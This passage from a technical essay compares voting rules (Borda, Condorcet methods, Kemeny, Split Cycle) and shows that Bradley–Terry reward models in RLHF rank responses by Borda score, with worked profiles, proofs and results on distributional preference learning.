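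*Split Cycle* (Holliday and Pacuit, 2020) defines immunity to spoilers, a criterion against such effects. Suppose X would win without Y, and more voters prefer X to Y than the reverse. If Y then enters and doesn't win, X must still be among the winners. Ranked pairs and Kemeny violate this criterion in the example above, and Schulze violates it in other profiles. Borda violates it in Profile 1, where A wins without C and B wins with C.

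Holliday and Pacuit's method, Split Cycle, discards the weakest majority in each cycle. Each remaining majority counts as a defeat, and every undefeated candidate wins. In Profile 2, it discards C over A, so A wins. With the thirteen voters, it discards D over A and A over B, leaving A and B undefeated. Holliday and Pacuit insist that defeat should be direct, so that X can eliminate Y only if more voters prefer X to Y. Schulze's method violates this condition by ranking B above A although seven of the thirteen voters prefer A to B. A's supporters might reasonably object to an explanation of their loss that depends on D.

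Split Cycle's drawback is that it leaves more ties. In simulations with seven candidates and up to a few thousand voters, it produced several winners in about 1% more profiles than Schulze did. Holliday and Pacuit also prove that some ties are unavoidable under a stricter condition than immunity to spoilers, one that requires X to stay among the winners whether or not Y wins. With four or more candidates, no rule that meets this condition and one mild further assumption can make ties disappear as the number of voters grows.

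Ties are a smaller problem in training than in an election, since two responses can have the same reward. A larger problem is that Split Cycle's defeats need not form a ranking. D can defeat C, and C can defeat B, without D defeating B. A developer who wants scores for all the responses would need another rule to turn the defeats into an order. If a single answer is enough, a tie can also be broken at random, and maximal lotteries do this with odds that depend on the margins.

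### Clones

Tideman proposed the independence of clones criterion in 1987. Candidates are clones if no voter ranks an outsider between any two of them. A voting rule satisfies the criterion if adding or removing a clone never changes whether any given outsider wins or whether at least one of the clones wins.

We can add a near-copy of C, called C′, to Profile 2, with every voter ranking it directly below C. Under Copeland's rule, A now loses to two candidates and beats one, so its score drops to −1. B and C score 1 each, so A is no longer a winner. Under Kemeny's rule, the ranking A>B>C>C′ overrules the majorities for C over A and C′ over A, whose margins total 0.40. B>C>C′>A overrules only the majority for A over B, which has a margin of 0.30. B now wins because Kemeny's rule adds up margins, and adding C′ means the majority for C over A is in effect counted twice.

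Minimax still elects A after this change, but it fails in the example with D. A, B and C are clones there because every ballot ranks them together, and the cycle among them gives each a worse defeat than D's.

Ranked pairs, Schulze and Split Cycle are independent of clones because they compare the sizes of individual majorities without adding them together, and a clone only repeats the original's margins against candidates outside the clone set. Holliday and Pacuit note that ranked pairs must handle ties carefully to satisfy the criterion fully.

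Clone independence covers fewer cases than its name suggests. Two almost identical responses from a language model stop being clones if even one annotator ranks a third response between them. Holliday and Pacuit make the same point about the American presidential election of 2000, in which Ralph Nader took votes from Al Gore. Some voters would surely have ranked George W. Bush between the two, so clone independence does not apply to that election. Holliday and Pacuit's spoiler criterion still applies if a majority preferred Gore to Nader.

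### The no-show paradox

Under Borda, voting never gives a voter a worse result than abstaining. Condorcet methods cannot guarantee this, as an example with Kemeny's rule shows. Four voters hold the rankings A>B>C>D, B>C>D>A, C>D>A>B and D>A>B>C. The profile is symmetric among the candidates, so all four tie and a tie-break must pick the winner. Suppose it picks D. If the first voter, who ranks D last, had abstained, Kemeny's rule would have returned C>D>A>B and C would have won. She prefers C to D, so voting gave her a worse result. If the tie-break picks another candidate, the same happens to the voter who ranks that candidate last.

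Hervé Moulin proved in 1988 that every Condorcet method that always picks a single winner is subject to the no-show paradox when there are at least four candidates and 25 voters. Brandt, Geist and Peters (2016), in *Optimal Bounds for the No-Show Paradox via SAT Solving*, lowered the number of voters to 12. They translated the question into a large formula in propositional logic and had a program search for a rule that satisfied it. The program found none, and they extracted a short proof from the failed search.

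Suppose the rule is a Condorcet method and voting never hurts the voter. The proof starts with ten voters: 2 rank A>B>D>C, 2 rank D>C>A>B, 3 rank B>D>C>A and 3 rank C>A>B>D. Swapping A with D and B with C on every ballot gives the same ten ballots. We can therefore assume that A or B wins, since the same argument with the names swapped covers C and D.

1. Add two voters who rank A>B>C>D. They must do at least as well as before, so the winner among the twelve is A or B.
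2. Suppose it is A. Remove two of the B>D>C>A voters. They rank A last, so A must still win, or else they would have done better by staying away. Then add a voter who ranks A>C>D>B. A must win again, but C now beats every rival by 6 votes to 5, which is a contradiction.
3. So B wins among the twelve. Remove a D>C>A>B voter, who ranks B last, and B must still win. Remove two C>A>B>D voters. Their absence can't produce a winner they like better than B, so either B or D wins.
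4. Suppose B wins. Add two voters who rank B>A>D>C, and B must still win. But A now beats B and C by 6 to 5 and D by 7 to 4.
5. Suppose D wins. Remove an A>B>C>D voter and add three who rank D>C>B>A, and D must still win. But B now beats A and C by 6 to 5 and D by 7 to 4.

Every case ends in a contradiction. Placing further candidates at the bottom of all the ballots extends the result to longer lists.

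With four candidates, twelve is the smallest number of voters at which every Condorcet method can leave someone worse off for voting. For up to eleven voters, the program found a Condorcet method that never does this. The method is a table that assigns a winner to each of about 1.2 million patterns of margins, and in 99.8% of them it picks a minimax winner. Brandt and colleagues show that minimax itself can still fail with seven voters, and Kemeny with four. A developer with a small panel could in principle use the table, though it would be hard to explain to the panel why a particular response won.

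Holliday and Pacuit doubt that the requirement is reasonable. In one of their examples, adding two voters who rank B above D produces the same margins as before, but with the candidates' names exchanged. Any rule that depends only on margins and not on candidates' names must then change the winner from B to D. Although the new voters prefer B to D, their ballots also increase another candidate's majority over B and reduce the majority that had kept D from winning.

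Holliday and Pacuit defend two weaker requirements that earlier authors proposed. Positive involvement requires that adding voters who rank X first does not stop X from winning, and negative involvement requires that adding voters who rank X last does not make X win. Split Cycle and minimax satisfy both, while Copeland, ranked pairs and Schulze satisfy neither. Brandt and colleagues cite a similar result by Joaquín Pérez, who found that nearly all common Condorcet methods fail a weakened form of participation.

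Allowing ties doesn't remove the conflict with participation. Brandt and colleagues prove that the paradox appears at 17 voters if voters judge a set of tied winners by its best candidate, and at 14 if they judge it by its worst.

Annotators work for pay and are unlikely to abstain in order to influence a model, so the incentive to abstain matters less here than in an election. Positive involvement matters more because, without it, a developer who collects more ballots ranking a response first can cause that response to lose first place.

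### Reinforcement and the exception for rankings

Borda also satisfies reinforcement: if two groups of voters have any winners in common, those shared winners are exactly the winners when the groups are merged. No Condorcet method for choosing winners satisfies it. For rules that treat all voters equally and all candidates equally, this follows from Young's 1975 theorem, because no scoring rule always elects the Condorcet winner. There is also a direct proof that uses only nine voters.

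In the first group, two voters hold each of the rankings A>B>C, B>C>A and C>A>B. Some candidate must win, and because the group is symmetrical we can call that candidate A. In the second group, two voters rank A>C>B and one ranks C>A>B. A is the Condorcet winner there, and therefore the only winner. By reinforcement, A must be the only winner among all nine voters. But five of the nine prefer C to A and five prefer C to B, so C is the Condorcet winner.

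Kemeny avoids the conflict if we apply reinforcement to whole rankings. A ranking's score is a sum over ballots, so a ranking that scores highest in both groups also scores highest when they are merged. The nine voters don't violate this version of reinforcement. Kemeny ties A>B>C, B>C>A and C>A>B in the first group and returns A>C>B in the second, so the groups have A as a top candidate in common but no ranking.

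Young and Arthur Levenglick proved in 1978 that Kemeny's method is the only neutral rule that satisfies both this kind of reinforcement and a Condorcet condition for rankings. The condition mainly requires that a candidate never be ranked directly above one that a majority prefers. Kemeny's method satisfies this because swapping two adjacent candidates changes the order of only that pair. If a ranking had them in the wrong order, swapping them would raise its score, so it could not have had the highest score.

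This is an argument for using Kemeny in reward training, which needs a ranking. If the votes of two separate groups of annotators yield the same Kemeny ranking of responses, pooling the votes preserves it. If the groups agree only on the best response, pooling can put a different response first.

### Kemeny's ranking as a best guess

Young gave another reason for using Kemeny's method in *Condorcet's Theory of Voting* (1988), which treats votes as noisy readings of a true ranking. Each voter judges each pair independently and gets it right with the same probability p, which is above one half. If a proposed ranking agrees with a of the voters' pairwise judgments and disagrees with d of them, the probability of seeing those judgments when that ranking is true is

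pᵃ(1 − p)ᵈ.

The total a + d is the same for every ranking, so the probability is highest for the ranking that agrees with the most judgments, which is Kemeny's. Independent errors can make one voter's answers form a cycle. Restricting the model to voters with consistent answers divides the probability by the same constant for every true ranking, so Kemeny's ranking remains the most likely.

The most likely ranking need not start with the candidate most likely to be best. To find that candidate, we assume that every ranking was equally likely beforehand and, for each candidate, add up the probabilities of all the rankings that put it first. When p is close to one half, no ranking is much more likely than the others. The different orders of the remaining candidates then cancel, so the sum depends only on the candidate's own support against its rivals, which is its Borda score. When p is high,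 the most likely ranking outweighs the rest, and its top candidate is a better guess than the Borda winner.

Twenty voters in the proportions of Profile 2 (8, 7 and 5) make 60 pairwise judgments. A>B>C agrees with 36 of them and B>C>A with 34. Summing the probabilities of the rankings that put each candidate first shows that B is more likely than A to be best only if p is below about 0.525. At p = 0.6, the share of judgments that agree with Kemeny's ranking, A is best with probability 62%, B with 32% and C with 6%. With 100 voters in the same proportions, the threshold falls to about 0.505. In this profile, Borda is therefore more likely to pick the best candidate only when voters are barely more accurate than a coin toss.

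The noise model assumes that a nearly equal pair of responses is as easy to judge as a very unequal one. Bradley–Terry assumes that larger gaps are easier to see, which seems more realistic for annotators. The noise-model argument for Kemeny also works only if disagreement is error. If annotators disagree because their values differ, the case for Kemeny has to rest on its axioms.

### Computing cost

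A computer can find the Copeland and minimax winners in one pass through the pairwise matrix. Schulze's method takes time proportional to the cube of the number of candidates, and Split Cycle can use a modified version of the same algorithm. Ranked pairs is fast if all the margins differ or a fixed order breaks ties. Finding every candidate that could win under some tie-breaking order is much harder, so Holliday and Pacuit had to limit their ranked pairs simulations to six or seven candidates.

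Kemeny's method is NP-hard, even with only four voters, so there is probably no algorithm that stays fast as the number of candidates grows. A developer who compares a handful of responses to each prompt can still try every ranking. There are 6 rankings of three responses, 5,040 of seven and about 3.6 million of ten. Better algorithms have solved some problems with 40 candidates in seconds, but other problems of that size took too long to be useful.

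### Rules and axioms compared

The table treats each method as a way of choosing winners. The participation row assumes that a tie-break always leaves a single winner.

| | Borda | Copeland | Minimax | Ranked pairs | Schulze | Split Cycle | Kemeny |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elects the Condorcet winner | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Never elects a Condorcet loser | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
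| Never elects B if all voters prefer A to B | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Monotonicity | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Clone independence | No | No | No | Yes, with care over ties | Yes | Yes | No |
| Immunity to spoilers | No | Yes | Yes | No | No | Yes | No |
| Reinforcement | Yes | No | No | No | No | No | For rankings only |
| Participation | Yes | No | No | No | No | No | No |
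| Positive involvement | Yes | No | Yes | No | No | Yes | No |
| Fast to compute | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, with a fixed tie-break | Yes | Yes | No |

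## Identifying the rule a reward model applies

A developer who fits a standard reward model with the Bradley–Terry loss implicitly applies a voting rule. The model ranks the responses to a prompt by their Borda scores in the ideal case where the developer has enough comparisons to know every cell of the pairwise matrix exactly, each pair of responses is compared equally often, and the model can give each response any score without affecting the others.

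### The Borda theorem

Under these conditions, if the scores r minimise the Bradley–Terry loss, then r(y) > r(z) exactly when y has a higher Borda score than z.

Written in terms of the pairwise shares, the loss for one prompt is

L(r) = −Σ P(y≻z) · log σ(r(y) − r(z)),

where the sum runs over all ordered pairs of different responses. The proof has three steps.

1. Differentiate the loss with respect to r(y). Each rival z contributes two terms that contain r(y), one for the voters who prefer y and one for those who prefer z. The first has slope −P(y≻z)·(1 − σ(r(y) − r(z))) and the second has slope (1 − P(y≻z))·σ(r(y) − r(z)). Together they come to σ(r(y) − r(z)) − P(y≻z), which is the share of support the model predicts for y against z minus the share y actually has.
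2. At the minimum, these differences add up to zero for each response, so Σ σ(r(y) − r(z)) = Σ P(y≻z), where both sums run over the rivals of y. The right-hand side is the Borda score of y in points per voter. In the language of tournaments, predicted wins equal observed wins.
3. Define f(t) = Σ σ(t − r(z)), where the sum now includes y itself. Comparing y with itself adds σ(0) = ½, so f(r(y)) equals the Borda score of y plus ½. The function f is the same for every response and always increases with t. A higher Borda score therefore goes with a higher reward, and equal Borda scores go with equal rewards.

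The proof requires no assumption about where the votes come from, so it holds even when the Bradley–Terry model does not describe the population and the majority preferences form a cycle.

This argument assumes that the loss has a minimum. If every voter prefers one response to all the others, raising its score always lowers the loss, so no finite score is best. *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model* (Hamilton, Tawn and Firth, 2023) gives the condition that rules this out: however we split the responses into two groups, at least one voter must prefer something in the second group to something in the first. Profile 1 meets this condition even though everyone prefers B to C, because some voters prefer C to A and some prefer A to B. Where the condition fails, a developer can add a penalty (λ/2)·Σ r(y)² to the loss, which guarantees exactly one minimum. The penalty adds λ·r(y)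 to the left-hand side in step 2, and because this term also increases with r(y), the scores still follow the Borda order.

### From chess tournaments to reward models

In 1929, Ernst Zermelo published the equation in step 2 in a paper on rating chess players from tournament results. Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry rediscovered the model in 1952, and it is now named after them. Halpern and colleagues trace the equation through several later papers, all of which assumed that the results came from a Bradley–Terry model. In 2009, Anderson and colleagues compared Zermelo's ranking directly with Borda voting and stated the theorem in nearly its present form. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, restated the theorem for reward models, with the penalty term, and explained what it implies when annotators disagree.

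Zermelo also gave a method for solving the equation. Write s(y) for e^(r(y)), the strength of y. Start with any positive strengths, and repeatedly replace each s(y) with

(Borda score of y) ÷ Σ 1/(s(y) + s(z)).

If all three responses in Profile 1 start at strength 1, the first round gives 1.2, 1.4 and 0.4, which are their Borda scores. Later rounds spread the strengths further apart without changing their order. *Convergence analysis of a family of Zermelo-type iterations for the Bradley–Terry model* (2026) notes that the method always converges but can be slow, and studies a faster variant. Reward models are neural networks, so developers train them by gradient descent instead, but under the ideal conditions both methods lead to the same scores.

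### Fitting the two profiles

Setting r(C) = 0 in Profile 1 gives r(A) ≈ 1.24 and r(B) ≈ 1.55. In Profile 2, r(A) ≈ 0.27 and r(B) ≈ 0.34. B comes first in both, as it does under Borda. The table compares the votes with the shares the fitted model predicts.

| | Profile 1, votes | Profile 1, model | Profile 2, votes | Profile 2, model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 60% | 42% | 65% | 48% |
| A over C | 60% | 78% | 40% | 57% |
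| B over C | 100% | 82% | 75% | 58% |

The model gets the majority wrong between A and B in both profiles, and between A and C in Profile 2. Each response's shares still add up to the same total in the model as in the votes. In Profile 1, for example, A's two shares add up to 120% in both.

*Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues, 2025) uses the same profile, with three colours as the candidates, and concludes that RLHF "implements Borda". That conclusion is accurate for the ideal case.

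The result may seem surprising, because for any single pair considered alone, minimising the loss gives the higher reward to the option the majority prefers. An, Nakshbandi and Du (2026) state this as a separate proposition in *Differential Voting*. If a share p of voters prefers A to B and there are no other responses, the loss is lowest when r(A) − r(B) = log(p/(1 − p)), which is positive whenever A has a majority. For A and B in Profile 1, this difference is about 0.41 in A's favour.

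With three responses, the pairs require incompatible score differences. A should score 0.41 above both B and C, while B should score infinitely far above C. If A and B had equal scores, the loss would be lowest when the model predicted 80% support for each of them over C.

- For A, the prediction against B would be 50% when the true share is 60%, which pushes A's score up by 0.1. The prediction against C would be 80% when the true share is 60%, which pushes it down by 0.2.
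- For B, the prediction against A would be 10 points too high, which pushes B's score down by 0.1. The prediction against C would be 20 points too low, which pushes it up by 0.2.

On net, B moves up and A moves down, so the unanimous vote against C puts B in first place, above A.

In Profile 1, A>B>C agrees with more of the pairwise votes (73%) than any other ranking, but minimising the loss produces scores that rank B>A>C, which agrees with 67%. A developer who judged reward models by how often they predict annotators' choices would prefer A>B>C.

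The model's predictions for A over B, B over C and C over A are each about 18 points below the vote shares in Profile 1, and about 17 points below them in Profile 2. With three responses, this shared gap is the information that the fit discards. Adding the same amount to all three shares leaves every Borda score unchanged, because each response gains against one rival what it loses against the other. The votes can therefore contain a strong cycle, or none, and still produce the same rewards.

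### Which losses rank by Borda

The logistic loss is one of several losses that engineers use for pairwise comparisons. Let t be the score of the response that the annotator preferred minus the score of the other one, and let ℓ(t) be the loss on that vote. If ℓ(t) − ℓ(−t) is a negative constant times t, the votes affect the total loss only through each response's Borda score. If ℓ is also strictly convex, meaning that its slope always increases, the argument in step 3 holds and the scores that minimise the total loss rank the responses by Borda score.

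| Loss | ℓ(t) | ℓ(t) − ℓ(−t) | Always ranks by Borda |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic | log(1 + e^(−t)) | −t | Yes |
| Squared | (1 − t)² | −4t | Yes |
| Probit | −log Φ(t) | Not linear | No |
| Exponential | e^(−t) | e^(−t) − e^t | No |
| Hinge | max(0, 1 − t) | −2t up to t = 1, then −(1 + t) | No |

Squared loss gives the simplest result, because it fits the score gaps directly to the majority margins. Each response's score is its average margin over all the responses, counting its margin against itself as zero, so the scores are a linear function of the Borda scores. In Profile 1, with the scores shifted so that C is at zero, A scores 0.53 and B scores 0.67.

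The probit loss belongs to the Thurstone–Mosteller model, which replaces the logistic function with Φ, the cumulative normal distribution. A small change to Profile 1 makes the probit loss and Borda disagree. Suppose 60% of voters rank A>B>C, 21% rank B>A>C and 19% rank B>C>A. Borda puts A first, with 1.41 points to B's 1.40, and the logistic loss puts A ahead of B by about 0.02. The probit loss puts B ahead by about 0.03, and the exponential loss by 0.10. The probit and exponential losses penalise votes that contradict a large gap more heavily than the logistic loss does. Here, the fitted model puts A far above C, so the 19% who prefer C to A have a disproportionately large influence on the scores.

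The hinge loss has the opposite bias, because it stops falling once the gap reaches 1. In Profile 1, it gives A and B the same score, 1 above C. B's unanimous support against C can't widen their gap beyond 1, so it can't raise B above A.

An and colleagues describe the logistic, exponential and hinge losses all as "Borda-like scoring". The label is exact for the logistic loss under the conditions above. For the other two, we should take it to mean that their results also depend on support across all rivals and may not rank a majority's favourite first. The difference between the losses will often be small. It appeared in my modified profile only because of a near-tie, and Hamilton and colleagues report that logistic and probit fits are usually very similar in practice.

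There is also a statistical reason why the logistic model in particular leads to Borda. Hamilton and colleagues attribute to Bühlmann and Huber (1963) the result that Bradley–Terry is the only model of its kind in which win totals are a sufficient statistic, meaning that they hold all the information in the data about the strengths. To see why, take a record in which A beat B, B beat C and C beat A, and reverse all three results. Nobody's total changes. If the totals hold all the information, the strengths can't make one of these records more likely than the other, so

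P(A≻B) · P(B≻C) · P(C≻A) = P(B≻A) · P(C≻B) · P(A≻C).

This equation says that odds multiply along a chain of comparisons, which is the defining property of the Bradley–Terry model.

### When the choice of rule makes no difference

If the Bradley–Terry model is true of the population, the fitted scores equal the true ones, and Borda and the Condorcet methods all give the same ranking. In every pair, a majority prefers the higher-scoring response, so the Condorcet methods have no cycles to resolve. The higher-scoring response also has more support against any third response, so its Borda score is higher. Minimax can misplace candidates below first place on other profiles, but it gives the same ranking here because every other response has its worst defeat against the top one, and that defeat is larger the lower the response's score.

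The rankings would agree under a much weaker condition, which is that whenever a majority prefers y to z, y does at least as well as z against every other response. Profile 1 violates this condition because a majority prefers A to B, but B does much better than A against C.

A developer with many votes per pair can check the Bradley–Terry assumption with the cycle equation above. In Profile 1, the left-hand side is 0.24 and the right-hand side is 0. In Profile 2, they are about 0.29 and 0.04. With only one or two annotators per pair, the estimates are too rough for this test to be very informative about a single prompt.

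Even if each annotator's choices follow a Bradley–Terry model, averaging the choice probabilities of annotators who score responses differently does not usually give a Bradley–Terry model for the group. The assumption that the group follows one is most plausible for prompts where annotators share a standard and differ only through error, which are also the prompts where the choice of rule matters least.

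### From reward to policy

Because the ideal policy multiplies each response's base probability by exp(β·r(y)), training raises or lowers responses relative to the base model in Borda order.

Suppose the base model produces A, B and C equally often and β = 5. The rewards fitted to Profile 1 then make B about 4.6 times as likely as A, and the policy produces B 82% of the time, A 18% and C less than 0.1%. At β = 1, B would be only about 1.4 times as likely as A. The Borda order applies to the change in each answer's frequency from the base model, so the final frequencies can follow a different order. If the base model produced A six times as often as B, A would still be more common than B at β = 5.

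Direct preference optimisation leads to the same policy in the ideal case. Solving the policy formula for the reward gives

r(y) = (1/β) · log(π(y)/π_base(y)) + a constant.

DPO puts this expression into the Bradley–Terry loss and minimises over policies. The constant cancels because the loss compares two responses to the same prompt. Any set of rewards corresponds to some policy, so searching over policies finds the same minimum as searching over rewards. The ratio π(y)/π_base(y) therefore follows the Borda order.

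*Aggregation* makes the stronger claim that this ratio is proportional to the Borda score, but the derivation doesn't support it. In Profile 1, B's Borda score is about 1.2 times A's for every β, while B's ratio is 1.4 times A's at β = 1 and 4.6 times A's at β = 5. The chapter also warns that DPO no longer corresponds to any clean voting rule if the Bradley–Terry model is false. This is overstated, since the theorem doesn't require the model to be true. The chapter's warning about which pairs of responses annotators see does matter, because the Borda score becomes a weighted average when some rivals come up more often than others.

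A real policy also shares its parameters across all prompts and responses, which can break the Borda order, and training usually stops before reaching the exact minimum. A deployed model may therefore depart from the rule that the theorem identifies for the training objective.

### Hidden context and expected utility

Siththaranjan and colleagues present the theorem as a result about hidden context, their term for anything that affects a label but isn't an input to the reward model. Examples are the annotator's identity, the instructions the annotator followed, the day of the week, and random lapses of judgment. Response y has utility u(y, z) in context z, but the labels reflect only the share of contexts in which one response has higher utility than another. The reward model must give each response a single score, and the theorem shows that it combines the contexts by Borda count.

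Their motivating example is a chatbot that advises high-school students on college admissions. Most of its customers have high incomes and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. If these customers label the data, the chatbot learns to mention the grant less. Suppose 80% of users lose 1 unit of utility from reading about it and 20% gain 10. Mentioning it is then worth 1.2 units per user on average, but it loses a vote 80 to 20.

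This can happen even when a majority prefers the option with the higher average utility. Suppose 60% of annotators value response A at 10 and the rest value it at 0. For B, 90% value it at 3, and the other 10%, who all value A at 0, value it at 1. Everyone values C at 2. The averages are 6 for A, 2.8 for B and 2 for C. A majority agrees with this order on every pair, since 60% prefer A to B, 60% prefer A to C and 90% prefer B to C. But Borda gives B 1.3 points and A 1.2, so the reward model ranks B first. Majority preference and average utility both favour A, so a supporter of B needs another reason, such as that everyone gets some value from B.

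A developer who collected honest ratings on a common scale could avoid this, because fitting a score to the ratings by least squares recovers each response's average utility. Comparisons can't always recover that average. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove this with two responses, one worth 0 to every annotator. If the other is worth 3 to half the annotators and −1 to the rest, its average is 1. If it is worth 1 to half and −3 to the rest, its average is −1. Both cases produce a 50–50 vote, so no algorithm can tell them apart, however many comparisons it has.

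Preference learning ranks responses by average utility if hidden context adds independent, identically distributed noise to each response's average utility and the noise meets mild conditions. This assumption fits ordinary mistakes better than differences in values, because a controversial answer divides annotators more than a plain one does, so the noise does not have the same distribution for both.

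The paper also shows that a response's Borda score is its percentile among all responses in a context, averaged over contexts. Borda rankings can differ from average-utility rankings because Borda replaces each annotator's utilities with ranks before averaging. If an annotator's utilities follow a bell curve, going from good to excellent changes the percentile very little, so Borda gives extreme preferences less weight than an average of utilities would. That hurts the low-income students, but Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that serving whoever has the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

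A simulation tested the theory on responses numbered from 0 to 1. Responses below 0.8 have a utility equal to their number. Those from 0.8 up have a utility of twice their number in half of the contexts and zero in the other half. Every response's average utility therefore equals its number, but the Borda formula gives responses 0.9 and 0.4 the same score. The learned scores closely followed the Borda scores and departed from average utility. This is good evidence that ordinary training finds the Borda solution in a simple problem, though a language model's responses are much more complex than single numbers.

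### Distributional preference learning

Siththaranjan and colleagues' remedy, distributional preference learning, trains the reward model to output a range of possible scores for each response. In one version, the model outputs a mean μ and a standard deviation s, and the probability that an annotator prefers y to z is

Φ((μ(y) − μ(z)) / √(s(y)² + s(z)²)).

In the other version, the model spreads probability over ten evenly spaced scores. The spread represents disagreement between contexts, so it doesn't disappear with more data. r², which is computed from this spread, is the fraction of the total variation in scores that comes from differences between the responses. A low r² suggests that hidden context explains much of the variation.

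They tested the method on Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset, in which annotators judged some pairs of responses for helpfulness and others for harmlessness. A model trained on both parts isn't given the standard used for each pair. In the original data, however, the prompts were a clue, because most harmlessness prompts were attempts to provoke bad behaviour. To remove this clue, the researchers had GPT-3.5 relabel a random half of the data by the opposite standard. When GPT-3.5 used the same standard as the original annotators, it agreed with them 63% of the time.

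The reward model was a fine-tuned version of Llama-2-7B, a small open model. The test used 187 prompts designed to trick a chatbot into a harmful answer, each with one safe and one harmful response. The jailbreak rate is the share of these pairs in which the reward model scored the harmful response higher. Helpfulness accuracy is the share of ordinary helpfulness comparisons in which the model agreed with the annotator.

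| Reward model | Training data | Jailbreak rate | Helpfulness accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Helpfulness only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Standard | Harmlessness only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Standard | Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Mean and deviation | Both | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Mean and deviation, cautious | Both | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Ten scores | Both | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Ten scores, cautious | Both | 13.4% | 66.2% |

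The cautious versions rank each response by the 1st percentile of its distribution instead of its mean. A harmful but helpful answer tends to have a high mean and a wide spread, so its 1st percentile is low. Compared with the standard model, the best cautious model cut the jailbreak rate from 25.1% to 13.4% (22 fewer pairs out of 187) and lowered helpfulness accuracy by two points. The improvement in jailbreak rate comes entirely from ranking by the 1st percentile, since both distributional models had higher jailbreak rates than the standard one when they ranked responses by mean.

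The method also detected the mixture of helpfulness and harmlessness data. In the first version, r² was 0.89 on helpfulness data, 0.77 on harmlessness data and 0.53 on both together. In the second version, the corresponding values were 0.63, 0.53 and 0.41. Because the values differ so much between versions, r² is more useful for comparing datasets within one version than as an absolute measure of disagreement.

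The experiment shows that mixing two standards in one score can make a reward model favour harmful answers, and that modelling the disagreement helps. It doesn't show that the network combined the standards by Borda count, since other ways of averaging them could have had a similar effect. The researchers tested the reward models but did not train a chatbot on them. The model, the attacks and half the labels date from 2023 or earlier, so the jailbreak rates are weak evidence about current systems.

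Ranking by a low percentile is also a choice about whose preferences count. If the hidden context is the standard an annotator applied, a low percentile lets the harmlessness standard block a response. If the hidden context is the annotator's identity, it lets a small group with strong objections outweigh everyone else. This protects minorities, but it also favours answers that nobody minds over answers that most people want.

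## Checking which responses are compared

The proof that a reward model ranks responses by Borda score assumes that annotators compare every pair equally often. In practice, a developer usually draws both responses from a language model, so a response that the language model writes often is also a frequent opponent for the others. The theorem still holds, but each response's score becomes an average weighted by how often it faced each opponent. Whoever collects the data therefore has some influence over which response ranks highest.

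### The opponents behind a Borda score

Let d(z) be the share of draws that produce response z, and suppose both responses in every pair come independently from d. Halpern and colleagues define the Borda score for this setting as

Borda(y) = Σ d(z) · P(y≻z),

where y counts as getting half the votes against itself. In the loss, the pair y and z now has weight d(y)·d(z), so the slope with respect to r(y) is

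d(y) · Σ d(z) · [σ(r(y) − r(z)) − P(y≻z)].

This is zero at the minimum, and the factor d(y) cancels. The rest of the proof is unchanged, so the rewards rank the responses by these weighted scores.

In Profile 1, the scores of A and B are

Borda(A) = 0.5·d(A) + 0.6·d(B) + 0.6·d(C),

Borda(B) = 0.4·d(A) + 0.5·d(B) + 1.0·d(C).

Since the three shares sum to 1, B's lead over A is 0.5·d(C) − 0.1, so B outranks A exactly when C makes up more than one fifth of the sampled opponents. The table splits the remaining opponents equally between A and B.

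| Share of C among opponents | Score of A | Score of B | Top response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.555 | 0.505 | A |
| 20% | 0.560 | 0.560 | Tie |
| 33% | 0.567 | 0.633 | B |
| 50% | 0.575 | 0.725 | B |

Every voter prefers B to C, yet how often C appears in the comparisons determines whether A or B wins. A gets 60% of the vote against either rival, so its score barely changes. B gets 100% against C but only 40% against A, so its score rises when more of its comparisons are against C instead of A.

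If a developer trains in several rounds, the winner could change for this reason alone. With equal sampling, the policy trained on Profile 1 at β = 5 almost never produces C. If the developer samples the next round of pairs from that policy, the new reward model scores A about 0.4 above B.

In Profile 2, any of the three responses can win. If the base model writes A 60% of the time, B 10% and C 30%, C comes first with 0.535, against 0.485 each for A and B. C wins because a majority prefers it to A, its most frequent opponent.

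This resembles a violation of independence of irrelevant alternatives, but it goes further. Arrow's condition concerns what happens when voters change their minds about C, whereas here no voter's preferences change. His framework doesn't include sampling frequencies, because its only input is the voters' rankings. Both problems arise because Borda uses C to measure A against B. Condorcet methods also violate independence, but once a developer knows each cell of the pairwise matrix accurately, further comparisons with C can't change the result.

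### Unequal comparison counts

The weighted Borda formula holds only if both responses in a pair come from the same distribution. If a developer pairs a new model's answers with an old model's, or collects extra votes on some pairs, that condition fails and the rewards may not follow any Borda score.

*Axioms for Learning from Pairwise Comparisons* (Noothigattu, Peters and Procaccia, 2020) studies scores fitted by maximum likelihood when the number of comparisons can differ from pair to pair. For Bradley–Terry, maximum likelihood means minimising the logistic loss. These scores satisfy versions of Pareto optimality and monotonicity, but they do not satisfy pairwise majority consistency or separability.

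Their Pareto condition is stated in terms of vote counts. If A wins most of its comparisons with B, and has more wins and fewer losses than B against every other response, then A scores at least as high as B. The condition holds because, if B scored higher, swapping the two scores would make the data more likely.

Monotonicity means that an extra vote for A over B never lowers A relative to any other response and never raises B relative to any other. An annotator can therefore be sure that her answer moves both scores in the direction she intended. But monotonicity also lets a data collector who favors one response help it win without false labels, by collecting more comparisons that it is likely to win. In an example from Noothigattu and colleagues, A beats B by 3 votes to 2, A beats C by 3 to 2, and B beats C by 10 to 1. The majorities give A>B>C, but the Bradley–Terry scores are about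 0.32 for B, 0 for A and −1.26 for C. If B had only three wins over C, A would still come first. At four wins, A and B tie, and each further vote for B over C puts B further ahead.

The example violates pairwise majority consistency, which requires the fitted ranking to match the majority ranking when there is one. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* says that the results of Noothigattu and colleagues depend strongly on unequal counts, but this is mistaken for pairwise majority consistency. Profile 1 violates it with equal counts. The example from Noothigattu and colleagues also does so if we keep its vote shares and give every pair the same number of comparisons, since B then gets 1.31 Borda points and A gets 1.20.

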